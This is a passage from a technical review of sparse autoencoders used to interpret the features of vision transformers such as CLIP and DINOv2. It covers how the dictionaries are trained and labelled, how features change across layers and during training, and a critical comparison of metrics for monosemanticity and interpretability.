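An SAE trained on CLS tokens describes whole images, while one trained on patch tokens describes places within them. CLS tokens are of little use in early layers because they start out identical across images and have collected little information from the image. Olson and colleagues trained SAEs on the CLS tokens of every DINOv2 layer and found little feature activity in the earlier ones. In the CLIP suite, only 2 of the 2,048 features examined at layer 2 were active on the CLS tokens of at least 10 images out of 500,000, compared with about a fifth at layer 20.

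Training on all tokens covers both the CLS token and the patch tokens, but the CLS token is then only one of 257 tokens per image in the large CLIP model. Reconstructing it badly hardly raises the average loss, so a low overall FVU doesn't guarantee a good dictionary for the token on which CLIP's output depends. Among the patch tokens, those near the edge of the image were easier to reconstruct than those in the middle, according to *CLIP-Scope?*, a post on the same suite. The post suggests that the middle contains more information because the main objects are usually there, but it describes its findings as preliminary.

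Researchers usually train one SAE per layer, because the activations change from block to block. Feature 300 at layer 5 is therefore unrelated to feature 300 at layer 6, and following a concept through the network requires matching features between layers, for example by comparing their directions. Kim and colleagues took about half a day to train each SAE on one graphics card.

**Dictionary size and active features.** Kim and colleagues varied both the number of features m and the number of active features k, and fitted the reconstruction loss with a formula of this form:

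L(m, k) = (a term that depends on m and k) + (a term that depends only on k)

The formula accounted for at least 99% of the variance in the loss in every layer. Its second term means that widening the dictionary can't make up for a k that is too small. Deeper layers generally needed more features or a larger k to reach the same FVU, except for the last two, which needed fewer features. Using the same k for every layer, as in the CLIP suite, therefore gives reconstructions of unequal quality.

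A larger k lowers the FVU but makes the explanation longer. Even with k = 32, the suite's SAEs describe one layer of one image with 257 × 32 = 8,224 strengths, although neighbouring patches often share features. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* found that sparsity and a wide dictionary did the most to make features monosemantic. This is a reason to keep k small and m large.

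Autoencoder widths are easiest to compare as a multiple of the activation's width, called the expansion factor. Stevens and colleagues use 24,576 features for activations of 768 numbers, an expansion factor of 32. The CLIP suite's documentation gives a factor of 16, but the suite uses 65,536 features for activations of 1,024 numbers, which is a factor of 64.

**Training images.** An SAE can learn a direction only if the training images activate it. ImageNet has over a hundred classes of dogs, but CLIP was trained on a much wider range of images. An SAE trained on ImageNet may therefore have many features for dog breeds but none for charts or screenshots, even if CLIP represents them well. The CLIP suite avoids much of this mismatch by training its SAEs on LAION-2B, the same dataset as its CLIP model.

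Stevens and colleagues trained on 100 million patch activations, less than half of what ImageNet's 1.2 million training images provide. Their choice of λ and the learning rate is more questionable, because they compared the features from different settings by eye. This probably gives more recognisable features, but it also means their examples are recognisable partly because of how they chose the settings.

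### How a feature gets its meaning

Researchers usually name a feature by running a large collection of images through the ViT and the SAE and looking at the images on which the feature is strongest. If those images all show tennis, the researchers call it a tennis feature.

The images that activate a feature most strongly are an unusual sample of the images it responds to. If a feature is active on 1% of 1.2 million images, the top nine are less than a thousandth of those 12,000. A feature could respond strongly to dogs and half as strongly to carpets, and the top nine images would show only dogs. Sampling images from the whole range of activation strengths would reveal the carpets too.

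The label a feature gets also depends on which images are used to interpret it. Stevens and colleagues searched DINOv2's SAE for a feature for Brazil and found one that was active on their few hand-picked Brazilian photographs. But the ImageNet images that activated it most showed lamps, so they rejected the label. Conversely, a real Brazil feature would be hard to identify from a collection with few pictures of Brazil.

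In early layers, a feature may be active on a single patch, so whole images are often uninformative. Kim and colleagues therefore also show the patches that activate a feature most. Sixteen photographs that look unrelated may share a small diagonal edge. In late layers, a cropped patch can be misleading because attention has brought information from the rest of the image into its token. A patch of plain green might activate a "golf" feature because of a player elsewhere on the lawn. For these layers, Kim and colleagues add the class labels of the images that activate the feature most and a projection of the feature onto the classifier's class vectors.

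A heat map laid over the image shows the feature's strength at every patch. Stevens and colleagues use such maps to highlight the relevant parts of their example images. The map shows which tokens contain the feature, but the evidence for it may lie elsewhere in the image. In large ViTs, for example, some background tokens store global information, so the map could light up over an empty sky.

SAEs trained on CLS tokens don't give feature activations for individual patches, so Olson and colleagues computed relevancy maps, which estimate how much each region of the image contributed to a feature's activation. For a feature that responds to several kinds of whale, the maps highlighted the whales. Relevancy maps come closer than patch activations to showing what caused a feature to activate, but they depend on the attribution method's approximations.

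People can't label every feature by hand. The CLIP suite contains 524,288 features, and at one minute each they would take more than four years of full-time work. Chiaburu and colleagues automate the task in these steps:

1. They divide each image into a grid, and a captioning model describes every cell.
2. For each feature, they pick the 10 images that activate it most.
3. A language model receives the captions for five of these images, together with the feature's strength in each cell on a scale from 0 to 10, and writes an explanation of what the feature responds to.
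4. A language model then uses the explanation to predict the strengths on the other five images and on five random ones, and the match with the real strengths gives the explanation a score.

The language model receives only the captions. If they mention "a brown dog" but not the direction of its fur, the explanation can't identify a feature for diagonal texture. Chiaburu and colleagues also found that grid size strongly affects the quality of the explanations, so a poor explanation may result from the captions rather than the feature.

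Another automatic method uses CLIP to find the word or phrase that best matches the top images. Kim and colleagues object that it depends on a predefined list of concepts and misses subtle ones that CLIP doesn't represent well. They used human annotators instead, who could label a feature "polysemantic" or "uninterpretable" rather than invent a name for it. They concede that such labels are still subjective. People can also struggle to name a feature, because a set of patches can look obviously alike in a way that is hard to put into words.

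### Other ways to split an activation

SAEs are one of several dictionary learning methods. Fel and colleagues show that many of these methods solve the same problem under different restrictions. Each fits directions and strengths so that the directions, weighted by their strengths, add up as closely as possible to the activations.

| Method | Strengths | Directions |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | One direction per activation, at strength 1 | Free |
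| PCA | Positive or negative, usually all in use | At right angles to one another |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation | Never negative | No negative coordinates |
| K-SVD | At most k in use, positive or negative | Free |
| SAE | Few in use, never negative, computed by an encoder | Free |

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activations vary most. For a given number of directions, no other linear method reconstructs the data with a smaller squared error. But the directions must be perpendicular, so concepts in superposition would have to share them. In the two-dimensional example, PCA could find only two directions for the three concepts.

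An overcomplete dictionary has more directions than dimensions, so each concept can have its own direction. But the extra directions are useful only with a sparsity constraint. Without one, infinitely many combinations of the 24,576 strengths give the same 768-number activation. The SAE could even copy its input with only 1,536 features, one for the positive and one for the negative values of each coordinate, which would explain nothing.

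Sparsity limits each description to a few directions, which also makes it short enough for a person to read. K-means is the extreme case, allowing only one direction, so it cannot combine concepts. To describe patches with any of 50 colours and any of 50 textures, it would need 2,500 directions, one for each pair, while a dictionary that allows two active features needs only 100. However, an SAE produces a sparse list whether or not the ViT itself combines concepts in this way.

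Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) combines directions only by adding them, so each direction tends to represent one part of the whole. It suits convolutional networks whose activations are never negative, but the residual stream of a ViT contains negative numbers. Fel and colleagues therefore tested two variants: semi-NMF, which requires only the strengths to be non-negative, and convex NMF, which builds its directions from the activations themselves, much as an archetypal SAE does. In four image networks, ordinary SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately than either variant at the same sparsity, although the older methods gave more stable dictionaries. SAEs also train on small batches with standard deep learning tools, which makes it easier to use hundreds of millions of activations.

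K-SVD is the older method most similar to an SAE, since it also learns an overcomplete dictionary with few active directions. It has no encoder, so it alternates between searching for the best few directions for each activation and updating each direction to reduce the remaining error. The search takes longer than one pass through an encoder, but it can avoid counting the overlap between directions twice. *Finding Monosemantic Subspaces and Human-Compatible Interpretations in Vision Transformers through Sparse Coding* (Valentin et al., 2025) reports that its version of K-SVD recovered about two-thirds of the signal in CLIP's image vectors, compared with one-sixth for an SAE.

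A careful search should beat an encoder on the same dictionary, but the size of this gap is weak evidence about SAEs in general. One-sixth is very low compared with the 64% to 76% that the CLIP suite's SAEs explain, so the baseline may have been poorly tuned or restricted to very few active features. The figures aren't directly comparable, though, because the CLIP suite's SAEs worked on different activations.

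In all these methods, naming comes last. With CLIP, a researcher can instead start with names, because its text encoder turns any phrase into a vector in the same space as the final image vector. Gandelsman and colleagues described what an attention head adds to that image vector by searching a fixed pool of phrases for those whose vectors accounted for most of the variation in the head's contribution.

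Every direction in such a dictionary comes with a description, so nobody has to guess it from pictures. But the descriptions are limited to the phrases in the pool, and the closest phrase may fit a head's output only loosely. The method also needs a text encoder that shares the image encoder's output space, so it doesn't work for DINOv2. Even in CLIP, the text vectors match only the final output, so they have the same weakness in early blocks as a classifier's class vectors.

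## Which features appear at which depth?

In the early layers of a ViT, SAE features mostly respond to colours, lines and other simple patterns. In later layers, more of them respond to objects and parts of objects. The most detailed evidence comes from *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, in which Kim and colleagues labelled 200 features by hand in each layer of a supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2, about 6,600 in all. (That total works out at 11 layers per network, which they number from 0 to 10, so they seem to have left out one of the 12 blocks.)

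### Labelling features by hand

Kim and colleagues sorted the features into 11 categories, according to what the most strongly activating patches or images had in common:

| Category | What the patches or images share |
|---|---|
| Line | A straight or curved line within the patch |
| Shape | A geometric shape, such as a circle, within the patch |
| Colour | The same colour, or an abrupt change of colour |
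| Texture | A texture or repeating pattern |
| Object | A concrete thing, such as sky, a dog or a dog's nose |
| Semantic | A high-level idea that one word may not describe |
| Background | Everything except the main object |
| Positional | A fixed place in the image, whatever it shows |
| Miscellaneous | A clear resemblance that fits no other category |
| Polysemantic | Several groups, each with its own meaning |
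| Uninterpretable | Nothing recognisable |

In the supervised ViT, colours and lines are prominent in the early layers, and objects make up a growing share of the features in deeper layers. CLIP and DINOv2 show similar patterns. DINOv2 learned without labels or text, so a network can evidently develop this progression without them.

The earliest features depend on how the patch grid cuts up the image. One feature in layer 0 responds to L-shaped corners, but only if the corner lies entirely within one patch. By layer 5, the features draw on more of the image, and one responds to the foreheads of many different animals.

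With 200 features per layer, small differences between layers could be due to chance. If a category's true share is 20% in two layers, the difference between the measured shares has a standard error of 4 percentage points. Unclear boundaries between categories add uncertainty. Sky counts as an object, so a feature for plain blue patches could be labelled as a colour or an object feature. An annotator who knows that the feature comes from a late layer may be more inclined to label it as an object. Kim and colleagues tried to limit such inconsistencies by writing definitions, grouping similar features and repeatedly cross-checking their labels.

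### Features, neurons and probes

To test whether SAE features are easier to interpret than neurons, Kim and colleagues drew 640 examples per layer at random from both and rated them without knowing which were which. Raters gave an example 1 if they could interpret it, 0.5 for "maybe" and 0 otherwise. Because interpretability researchers might be biased, 16 students without specialist knowledge of the field did the same task. Both groups gave features higher average scores than neurons in every layer.

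The comparison may make the SAEs look better than they are, because the "neurons" appear to be the coordinates of the residual stream. That space has no privileged basis, so there was little reason to expect its coordinates to be interpretable. Comparing the SAEs with the hidden units of the feed-forward modules would have been a harder test.

Scores were generally lower in the middle layers than in the early and late ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to features for abstract concepts that are hard to recognise, such as vanishing points or the narrow space between two objects. Poor reconstruction is a less likely explanation, since they required the SAEs in all layers to meet the same limit on unexplained variance. But a low score could also mean that a feature represents no single concept.

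*From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski et al., 2025), a study of neuron labels across ViT layers, supports much the same broad progression. But neuron labels are a poor check on the details, because a polysemantic neuron's label may describe only one of the things it responds to.

Linear probes are a more independent check, since their labels exist before anyone looks at the activations. In the supervised ViT that Sanghavi probed, object boundaries became readable about one block before depth, which fits a progression from simple to complex. Boundaries remained readable well into the later layers, where objects are more prominent among the SAE features. The two results are compatible because the share of features in a category doesn't measure how much information the layer holds about it. A linear probe could find most of the boundaries even if the layer had only a few line features among thousands.

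### Curves and positions

Two kinds of feature allow a more objective test than labelling, because researchers can describe in numbers what should activate them. The first is the curve detector, which earlier researchers had found in convolutional networks. Kim and colleagues made artificial images with a curve in every patch and varied the curves' angle and curvature. For each feature and angle, they recorded the strongest activation across all patches of the images with that angle.

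Each curve detector in the second layer of the supervised ViT responded to a particular angle, and together they covered the full circle. This is good evidence that the features are selective for angle. It is weaker evidence of how reliably they respond, because a feature that responds to only one curvature in one patch could produce the same peak as one that responds to every curve at that angle.

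Position detectors respond to a place in the image regardless of what it shows. To find them automatically, Kim and colleagues measured the mutual information between a feature's activity and the position of the patch. Let p be the share of all patches on which the feature is active, and pᵢ the share of images in which it is active at position i. The score is the average over all positions of

pᵢ log(pᵢ/p) + (1 − pᵢ) log((1 − pᵢ)/(1 − p))

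A feature that is equally active everywhere scores 0. With natural logarithms, a feature that is always active in the left half of the image and never in the right half scores 0.69, and one that is always active in a single row of the 14 by 14 grid and nowhere else scores 0.26.

Features scoring above 0.05 counted as position detectors. A perfect detector for one patch scores only 0.03 on a grid of 196 patches, so the search could have missed the most precise detectors. In the early layers, some of the detectors it found respond to very small areas, while others respond to rows or columns. The areas become more diffuse in deeper layers, probably because attention mixes information from different positions. Together, the detectors cover the whole grid.

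The position detectors in early layers are unsurprising, given the position embeddings. More interestingly, later layers still have features for position. Kim and colleagues also traced how simple line and position features contribute to more complex ones, which gives evidence about whether the network uses these features.

### How many features are active at once

The number of active features differs between patch tokens and the CLS token and changes with depth. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 49,152 features on a CLIP model with 32-pixel patches. In the residual stream, a patch token typically had 300 to 700 active features. The CLS token had few active features in the early layers and many more from around layers 6 and 7.

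Patches near the centre of the image had more active features than those near the edge, and still did in layer 11. This pattern matches the preliminary finding for a larger CLIP model that central patches are harder to reconstruct.

These counts depend heavily on the SAE's sparsity penalty. Joseph and colleagues also trained SAEs on the outputs of the first six feed-forward modules, using different penalties. The table gives the average number of active features for their strongest penalty and for a penalty one-tenth as large.

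| Layer | All tokens, strong penalty | CLS, strong penalty | All tokens, weak penalty | CLS, weak penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57 | 3 | 598 | 36 |
| 1 | 250 | 4 | 1,479 | 89 |
| 2 | 294 | 12 | 1,939 | 365 |
| 3 | 417 | 7 | 1,978 | 629 |
| 4 | 406 | 16 | 1,975 | 1,114 |
| 5 | 368 | 31 | 1,841 | 1,285 |

In layer 5, the CLS token still has only 31 active features with the strong penalty, but it has 1,285 with the weak penalty, more than two-thirds of the average for all tokens. The layer at which the CLS token seems to gain many active features therefore depends partly on the penalty. In the first layers, though, it has far fewer active features than the average token at either setting.

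With the strong penalty, the share of variance explained also falls from 89% in layer 0 to 77% in layer 5, even though more features are active. With the weak penalty, the share is at least 98% in every layer. Kim and colleagues likewise found most deeper layers of the residual stream harder to reconstruct.

Joseph and colleagues report that tokens in GPT-2, a language model, have only 20 to 50 active features, fewer than CLIP's patch tokens. They suggest that vision and language models differ fundamentally in how they process information. The counts are weak evidence for this, because changing the sparsity penalty can multiply them by ten. Someone else trained the GPT-2 SAEs, which may balance sparsity and accuracy differently from the CLIP SAEs. The tokens are also hard to compare, because a patch of 32 by 32 pixels can show several objects, while a GPT-2 token is usually a word or part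 of one.

### From single classes to wider categories

Late layers contain features for general categories as well as for single classes. Olson and colleagues measured this with WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a hierarchy and from which ImageNet takes its 1,000 classes. For each feature, they listed the ImageNet classes that activated it and found the smallest WordNet category that contained them all. The feature's coverage is

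coverage = (number of classes that activate the feature) / (number of ImageNet classes in that category)

Suppose a feature responds only to ImageNet's two breeds of corgi. The smallest category containing both is "corgi", and the coverage is 1. If the feature also responds to teapots, the smallest category has to include both dogs and kitchenware. It might contain nearly all 1,000 classes, and the coverage would drop to about 0.003. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can be too low for a feature with a single stray class. It is too high for a feature that responds to only one class, since the score is then automatically 1.

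They applied it to SAEs for the CLS token in all 40 layers of a large DINOv2 model:

| Directions | Number tested | Coverage above 0.99 | Coverage above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original coordinates | 61,440 | 0 | 0 |
| Random vectors | 491,520 | 6 | 6 |
| SAE features | 491,520 | 479 | 593 |

There are as many random vectors as SAE features, and almost none of the random vectors match a WordNet category, so the SAE's advantage is unlikely to be luck. But only about one SAE feature in a thousand has a coverage above 0.99, so WordNet describes very little of the dictionary.

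Features that match a complete category become more common towards the end of the network. In layer 24, most features respond either to one class or to a large mixture of unrelated classes. Layer 36 has 90 features that each respond to several classes and cover a complete category, such as whales, warships, woodwind instruments, or sharks and rays. By this measure, features for complete categories become common only after features for single classes have appeared, so the network's features don't progress from general to specific.

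Absorption could hide some general features. If a "dog" feature fails to activate on poodles, it misses 3 of ImageNet's more than 100 dog classes. Its coverage is then about 0.97, below the stricter threshold. But absorption would have to be much worse than this to explain the result, since lowering the threshold to 0.75 adds only 114 features.

The L1 penalty of these SAEs removes weak features, so the low feature activity in the early layers shows only that the CLS token varies too little there for the SAE to describe it at that penalty. Olson and colleagues went too far in concluding that the token contains no information in those layers. The counts for CLIP show how much a weaker penalty can change the result.

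### What the final features of DINOv2 are useful for

Different tasks use different features of the same layer. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an archetypal SAE with 32,000 features on the output tokens of a Base-size DINOv2 model with four registers. About 8 features are active per token, and they explain over 88% of the variance.

Fel and colleagues then took linear readouts for classification, segmentation and depth estimation and measured how much each feature contributed to them. If w is the weight vector of one output, dᵢ the direction of feature i and sᵢ its strength, the output is approximately

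w·h ≈ s₁(w·d₁) + s₂(w·d₂) + s₃(w·d₃) + …

A feature's importance is its average contribution, the mean of sᵢ times w·dᵢ. This measure favors features that are active on many tokens, even if their activation hardly varies. A feature that is always active at the same strength adds a constant to the output, so it can rank as important without helping to tell any two images apart.

Classification uses more of the dictionary than segmentation does, and segmentation uses more than depth estimation. Fel and colleagues think this probably reflects the number of outputs, since the classifier has to distinguish 1,000 classes. The 100 most important features for each task also have more similar directions than random features do, which the researchers interpret as a sign that each task uses its own low-dimensional part of the space. However, some of this similarity follows from selecting features that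 are important for the same task. If two directions each have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the same weight vector and are otherwise unrelated, their expected similarity to each other is 0.25.

In classification, the most important features for a class usually include some for the object or its parts. For several classes, including rabbits, foxes and cats, the top three also include a feature that is active almost everywhere except on the animal. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" features. Masking the animal makes them disappear, even though they were active on tokens outside it, so they are not ordinary background features.

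Fel and colleagues describe this as a kind of learned negation, meaning "the object is in the picture, but not here". A more modest explanation is that attention copies information about the animal into the surrounding tokens, where it takes a different form from the one it has in the animal's own tokens. The masking test supports both explanations. In either case, a heat map of the feature would wrongly suggest that the classifier recognises rabbits by the grass around them.

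The importance measure may also exaggerate the role of these features. If an object fills 20% of the image, an Elsewhere feature is active on four times as many tokens as an equally strong feature for the object, so its average activation is four times as high.

The 50 features most important for segmentation are all active along object borders, such as the outline of an animal's ears or the edge of a tower. Their directions form a tight cluster. Boundaries therefore remain easy to find in DINOv2's output, unlike in the last block of Sanghavi's supervised ViT, probably because only DINOv2's objective trains the final patch tokens directly.

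**Depth.** To find out what the depth features respond to, Fel and colleagues altered images in ways that remove some cues and preserve others. For example, they blurred away shadows, or smoothed surfaces while keeping the edges of objects. The 100 most important features fell into three main groups:

- Some respond to perspective, such as lines that converge in the distance.
- Others respond to shadows and gradual changes in lighting.
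- Others respond to abrupt changes in fine detail, such as the transition from a sharp foreground to a blurred background.

Some features respond to a mixture of these cues, so the groups are not a complete classification. The experiment still adds information that a depth probe can't provide, because a probe's error shows how well distance can be predicted from a layer, but not whether the prediction relies on perspective, shadows or just the height of a patch in the image.

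All three readouts were added to DINOv2, so the results show what a linear readout can extract from its output, not how the network itself uses these features.

### Features that belong to particular tokens

Most of the 32,000 features are active across many token positions, but some are active almost entirely on one kind of token. Fel and colleagues found these by measuring how evenly each feature's activity was spread over the token positions in 1.4 million images. Hundreds of features are active only on the register tokens and respond to properties of the whole image, such as lighting, motion blur, artistic style and wide-angle lens distortion.

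Only one feature is active exclusively on the CLS token, and it is active there for every image. It closely resembles the embedding that the network adds to that token at the start, so it probably just marks the token as CLS. The CLS token can still contain a lot of information, since it can share its other features with the patches or registers. The SAE was also trained on four register tokens for every CLS token, but that ratio alone is unlikely to explain the difference between one exclusive feature and hundreds.

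Three features are active across the whole dataset, at relatively low strength. They indicate whether a token lies on the left, right or bottom of the image. They are consistent with the diffuse position detectors that Kim and colleagues found in deep layers, and they conflict with the assumption that every feature is rarely active. Fel and colleagues treat them as one of several reasons to doubt that sparse directions fully describe the network.

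The two groups appear to disagree about the other features. Fel and colleagues report that rare features tend to be strong when they are active and common ones weak, while Kim and colleagues report that features with higher average activations are active more often. Both can be true if Kim and colleagues' averages include the tokens on which a feature is inactive. A feature active on 10% of tokens at strength 2 averages 0.2 across all tokens, while one active on 1% of tokens at strength 5 averages 0.05.

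### How features change during training

A feature may first appear in a different layer from the one it occupies in the finished network. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) followed the features of a small supervised ViT, with 12 blocks and a width of 192, through 300 epochs (passes through the training data). They trained SAEs with 960 features on the CLS token at many combinations of layer and epoch.

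Järve and colleagues used two comparisons to decide whether a feature from one layer and epoch was also present at another. First, they applied the original SAE to the new activations and checked whether the feature ranked the test images in a similar order. This can fail if the network still has the feature but represents it along a different direction. They therefore also searched the new layer's own SAE for the feature with the most similar ranking, which can fail if that SAE did not learn the feature. They used the higher of the two rank correlations as the similarity score.

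From these scores, they calculated each feature's average layer in each epoch. They counted a feature as migrating if it was concentrated in a few layers and its average layer moved by more than one during training. Most migration was towards earlier layers and happened early in training. In the most affected parts of the network, the average shift was about 2.5 layers. Migration towards deeper layers never involved more than 4% of the features from any starting point. Features in the deeper layers settled sooner, and more of them became stable.

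The network plausibly computes some properties in late blocks at first, then learns to make them available in earlier ones so that more blocks can build on them. The method can't test this directly because it measures only where a feature is detectable. The rank correlation is also a rough measure for sparse features. On average, 32 of the 960 features are active on an image, so a typical feature is inactive on about 97% of images, which all tie for last place. Järve and colleagues mention this problem, suggest other measures, and note that the experiment needs repeating with different random seeds and other networks.

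Features also become more specific during training. Järve and colleagues called a feature class-specific if its activation for the second-highest class was less than half that for the highest. They also looked for features that responded to a small group of classes sharing an immediate parent in WordNet.

| Epoch | Active features examined | One class | Small WordNet group | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
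| 1 | 825 | 8% | 0% | 92% |
| 100 | 959 | 27% | 2% | 71% |
| 200 | 1,308 | 31% | 3% | 67% |
| 300 | 1,406 | 33% | 3% | 64% |

Most of the increase in class-specific features came in the first 100 epochs. Class-specific features were no more likely to migrate than the others.

One result seems to contradict the usual progression with depth. On ImageNet, features in the deeper layers of this network responded to a wider range of classes than those in the early layers. When Järve and colleagues trained the same kind of network on only 10 broad classes, the pattern reversed. They suspect that dictionary size explains the difference, since an SAE with 960 features can't have a separate one for each of 1,000 classes but has more than enough for 10. If they are right, the width of the SAE can determine whether a layer's features look specific or general. Training wider SAEs on the same ImageNet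 activations would test this directly.

Fine-tuning, which Järve and colleagues did not study, trains a finished network on a new task. It could improve the network by creating new features or by linking existing ones to different classes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation* (2024), Lim, Choi and colleagues emphasise changes to existing concepts. Distinguishing the two possibilities requires care, because an SAE trained only on the original network has no directions for features that appear later. It would leave them in its reconstruction error or represent them as combinations of old ones. A second SAE, trained on the adapted network, could reveal new features, but some of its features might differ only because two SAEs rarely learn the same dictionary.

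## Can the features of a sparse autoencoder be trusted?

An SAE returns a dictionary of features even if the activations have no sparse structure, so a few convincing features are weak evidence about the rest. Researchers have tried to score whole dictionaries instead, but some of these scores have failed basic tests.

### The monosemanticity score

Kim and colleagues' blind raters found SAE features easier to interpret than the coordinates of the residual stream, but people can only rate a small sample. Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed a score that needs neither raters nor labels. A separate image encoder turns each image i into a vector eᵢ. If aᵢ is the feature's strength on image i, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the monosemanticity score is

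M = Σ aᵢaⱼ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) / Σ aᵢaⱼ

Both sums run over all pairs of different images. The score is a weighted average of the similarity between images, with the most weight on pairs in which both images activate the feature strongly.

Suppose a feature is active at strength 1 on two photographs of dogs and at strength 0.5 on a photograph of a carpet. The two dog photographs have a similarity of 0.8, and the carpet photograph has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. The score is (0.8 + 0.05 + 0.05)/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.45. Without the carpet, it would be 0.8.

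Pach and colleagues found that SAE features in CLIP scored higher than the network's own neurons. Their user study supported the score as a measure of what people perceive as a single concept.

However, the score tends to be higher for narrow features. A feature for the colour red may be perfectly monosemantic, but it responds to cars, flowers and flags, whose vectors are not very similar. A feature for one breed of dog will usually score higher, so the score is a poor way to judge the colour and line features of early layers.

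The score also depends heavily on the encoder used to compute it. Filus and Pokuciński (2026) showed this in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* with three image models: CLIP, BLIP-2 (another vision-language model) and a convolutional version of DINOv3. They used each model both as a network under study and as an encoder for the score. CLIP gave the highest scores as an encoder and DINOv3 the lowest, whichever network the SAE came from.

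Some encoders give all images similar vectors. The average similarity between two images, c, was 0.52 in CLIP, 0.33 in BLIP-2 and 0.07 in DINOv3. A feature that responded to images at random would have a score, M, of about c. Rescaling the score to (M − c)/(1 − c) would remove this baseline. A score of 0.6 would then become 0.17 with CLIP but 0.57 with DINOv3.

Filus and Pokuciński proposed a score without an encoder. They describe each image by the set of SAE features that are active on it, and compare two images by

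(number of features active on both) / (number of features active on at least one)

If one photograph activates "dog", "grass" and "ball", and another activates "dog", "grass" and "sofa", their similarity is 2/4. A feature's score is the average similarity between pairs of images that activate it.

For individual features, the correlation between the new score and the old one was strong in the SAEs for DINOv3, mostly above 0.75, but ranged from 0.22 to 0.90 in those for CLIP. The new score avoids the encoder's bias, but it uses the SAE to evaluate the SAE's own features. If several polysemantic features always respond to the same mixture of dog and carpet images, they make those images look similar and raise one another's scores.

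### Predicting a feature from its description

Chiaburu and colleagues score a feature by how well its automatically written description predicts where it is active. The score is the correlation between the feature's predicted and actual activation strengths. They adapted this method, known as automatic interpretability scoring, from research on language models. LLaVA 1.5 wrote the captions, describing each cell of a 4 by 4 grid.

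A score of 1 means the description predicts the feature's activity perfectly, apart from scale. When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions, the average score fell to about zero, so the predictions depend on what the captions describe. But the score also depends on the language model. For the same SAE, it was 0.20 with a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 and 0.35 with a 12-billion-parameter version.

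They compared the method with 16 people, who did the same task with images instead of captions. Across 14 test images, the language model's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). The study covered only two features, which responded to branches and water. Both are easy to name, so the study provides little evidence about features that people find hard to describe.

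The language model also predicted both features better than the average participant did. The score therefore measures how well a language model can predict a feature using captions, which may differ from how easily a person understands it.

**Disagreement between scores.** Chiaburu and colleagues then compared several metrics on 27 vision SAEs, one for each combination of three SAE types, three networks (DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard ViT) and three image collections. The SAE types were ReLU, TopK and matching pursuit, which chooses its features one at a time. The table gives averages for the nine SAEs of each type, except for the similarity column, which gives the range.

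| Type | Features active | Variance explained | Similarity of the closest two directions | Monosemanticity | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 50% | 96% | 0.21–0.31 | 0.040 | 0.26 |
| TopK | 20% | 94% | 0.75–1.00 | 0.022 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 95% | 0.84–0.99 | 0.006 | 0.35 |

All three types reconstruct the activations well, but they rank differently on the two interpretability scores. Matching pursuit has the lowest monosemanticity score and the highest prediction score. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that the usual metrics do not correlate with one another or with their new score, and that no single metric is enough.

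Three pairs of metrics correlated strongly by the study's own threshold of 0.6. One of these correlations showed that, among the 27 SAEs, the sparser ones had features with more similar directions. This seems to contradict the linear representation hypothesis, which calls for sparse features with nearly perpendicular directions.

This result depends on the ReLU SAEs, which are a poor test of the hypothesis. Half of their features are active at a time, so they are hardly sparse. For each network, their two closest directions also have the same similarity, to four decimal places, on all three image collections. The most likely explanation is that the random starting values determined this similarity and training left at least some directions unchanged. Without the ReLU SAEs, the pattern disappears. TopK SAEs have about 25 times as many active features as matching pursuit SAEs, but the average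 similarity of their closest directions is almost the same (0.93 and 0.95).

The two interpretability scores still disagree when the ReLU SAEs are excluded, but the monosemanticity scores are suspiciously low. They range from 0.0004 to 0.106, whereas Pach and colleagues report roughly 0.1 to 0.6. Chiaburu and colleagues trained on patches instead of whole images, which may explain part of the gap. But the score is a weighted average of similarities, so it should rarely fall far below the average for random images, which was 0.07 even in DINOv3. The two groups may therefore have normalised the score differently.

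The comparison also averages the scores over each SAE, which can hide agreement about individual features. Correlating the scores feature by feature within each SAE would be a better test.

### Comparing features with human labels

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compares SAE features with existing human labels for images. The labels come from CUB, a collection of bird photographs with 312 labelled attributes such as breast pattern, and from COCO, which has object labels. The SAEs take the whole-image vectors of CLIP and DINOv2 as input.

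For each label, they looked for the feature whose activity matched it best, measured by F1. They also allowed groups of up to three features, counting a group as active if any member was. An algorithm built each group one feature at a time, adding the one that best matched the labelled images not yet covered.

Suppose 20 of 100 birds have a striped belly. Feature A is active on 10 of them and no other birds, so its F1 is 0.67. Feature B is active on 8 of the other 10 striped birds and on 2 birds without stripes, so its F1 is 0.53. At least one of the two features is active on 18 of the 20 striped birds and on 2 birds without stripes, so their combined F1 is 0.90.

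Groups of features matched the labels better than single features did for every type of SAE. But on the bird attributes, even the groups scored well below linear probes trained on the same image vectors. Klotz and colleagues conclude that individual features recover only part of the information about the attributes. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the SAEs, since each probe was trained on the label it had to predict and could use every dimension of the vector. The matching also ignored how strongly the features activated and limited each group to three features. The results therefore show that much of the information is linearly readable but that a few on-or-off features capture little of it.

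A feature can match a label without responding to the attribute the label describes. If most birds with red breasts in a collection are cardinals, a feature that responds to cardinals will match the label "red breast". To detect such cases, Klotz and colleagues used an image-editing model to change one attribute at a time. They replaced attributes in the bird pictures, for example a plain breast with a spotted one, and removed an object from COCO pictures. They checked the edits with a classifier and by hand.

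The resulting score is

T = Δ(added) − Δ(removed)

Here Δ is the average change in the matched group's activity, where 1 means active and 0 inactive. If the group for "spotted breast" becomes active in 60% of the pairs and the group for "plain breast" becomes inactive in 50%, T is 0.6 − (−0.5) = 1.1. T can be at most 2 for the birds and 1 for COCO, where the edits only remove objects.

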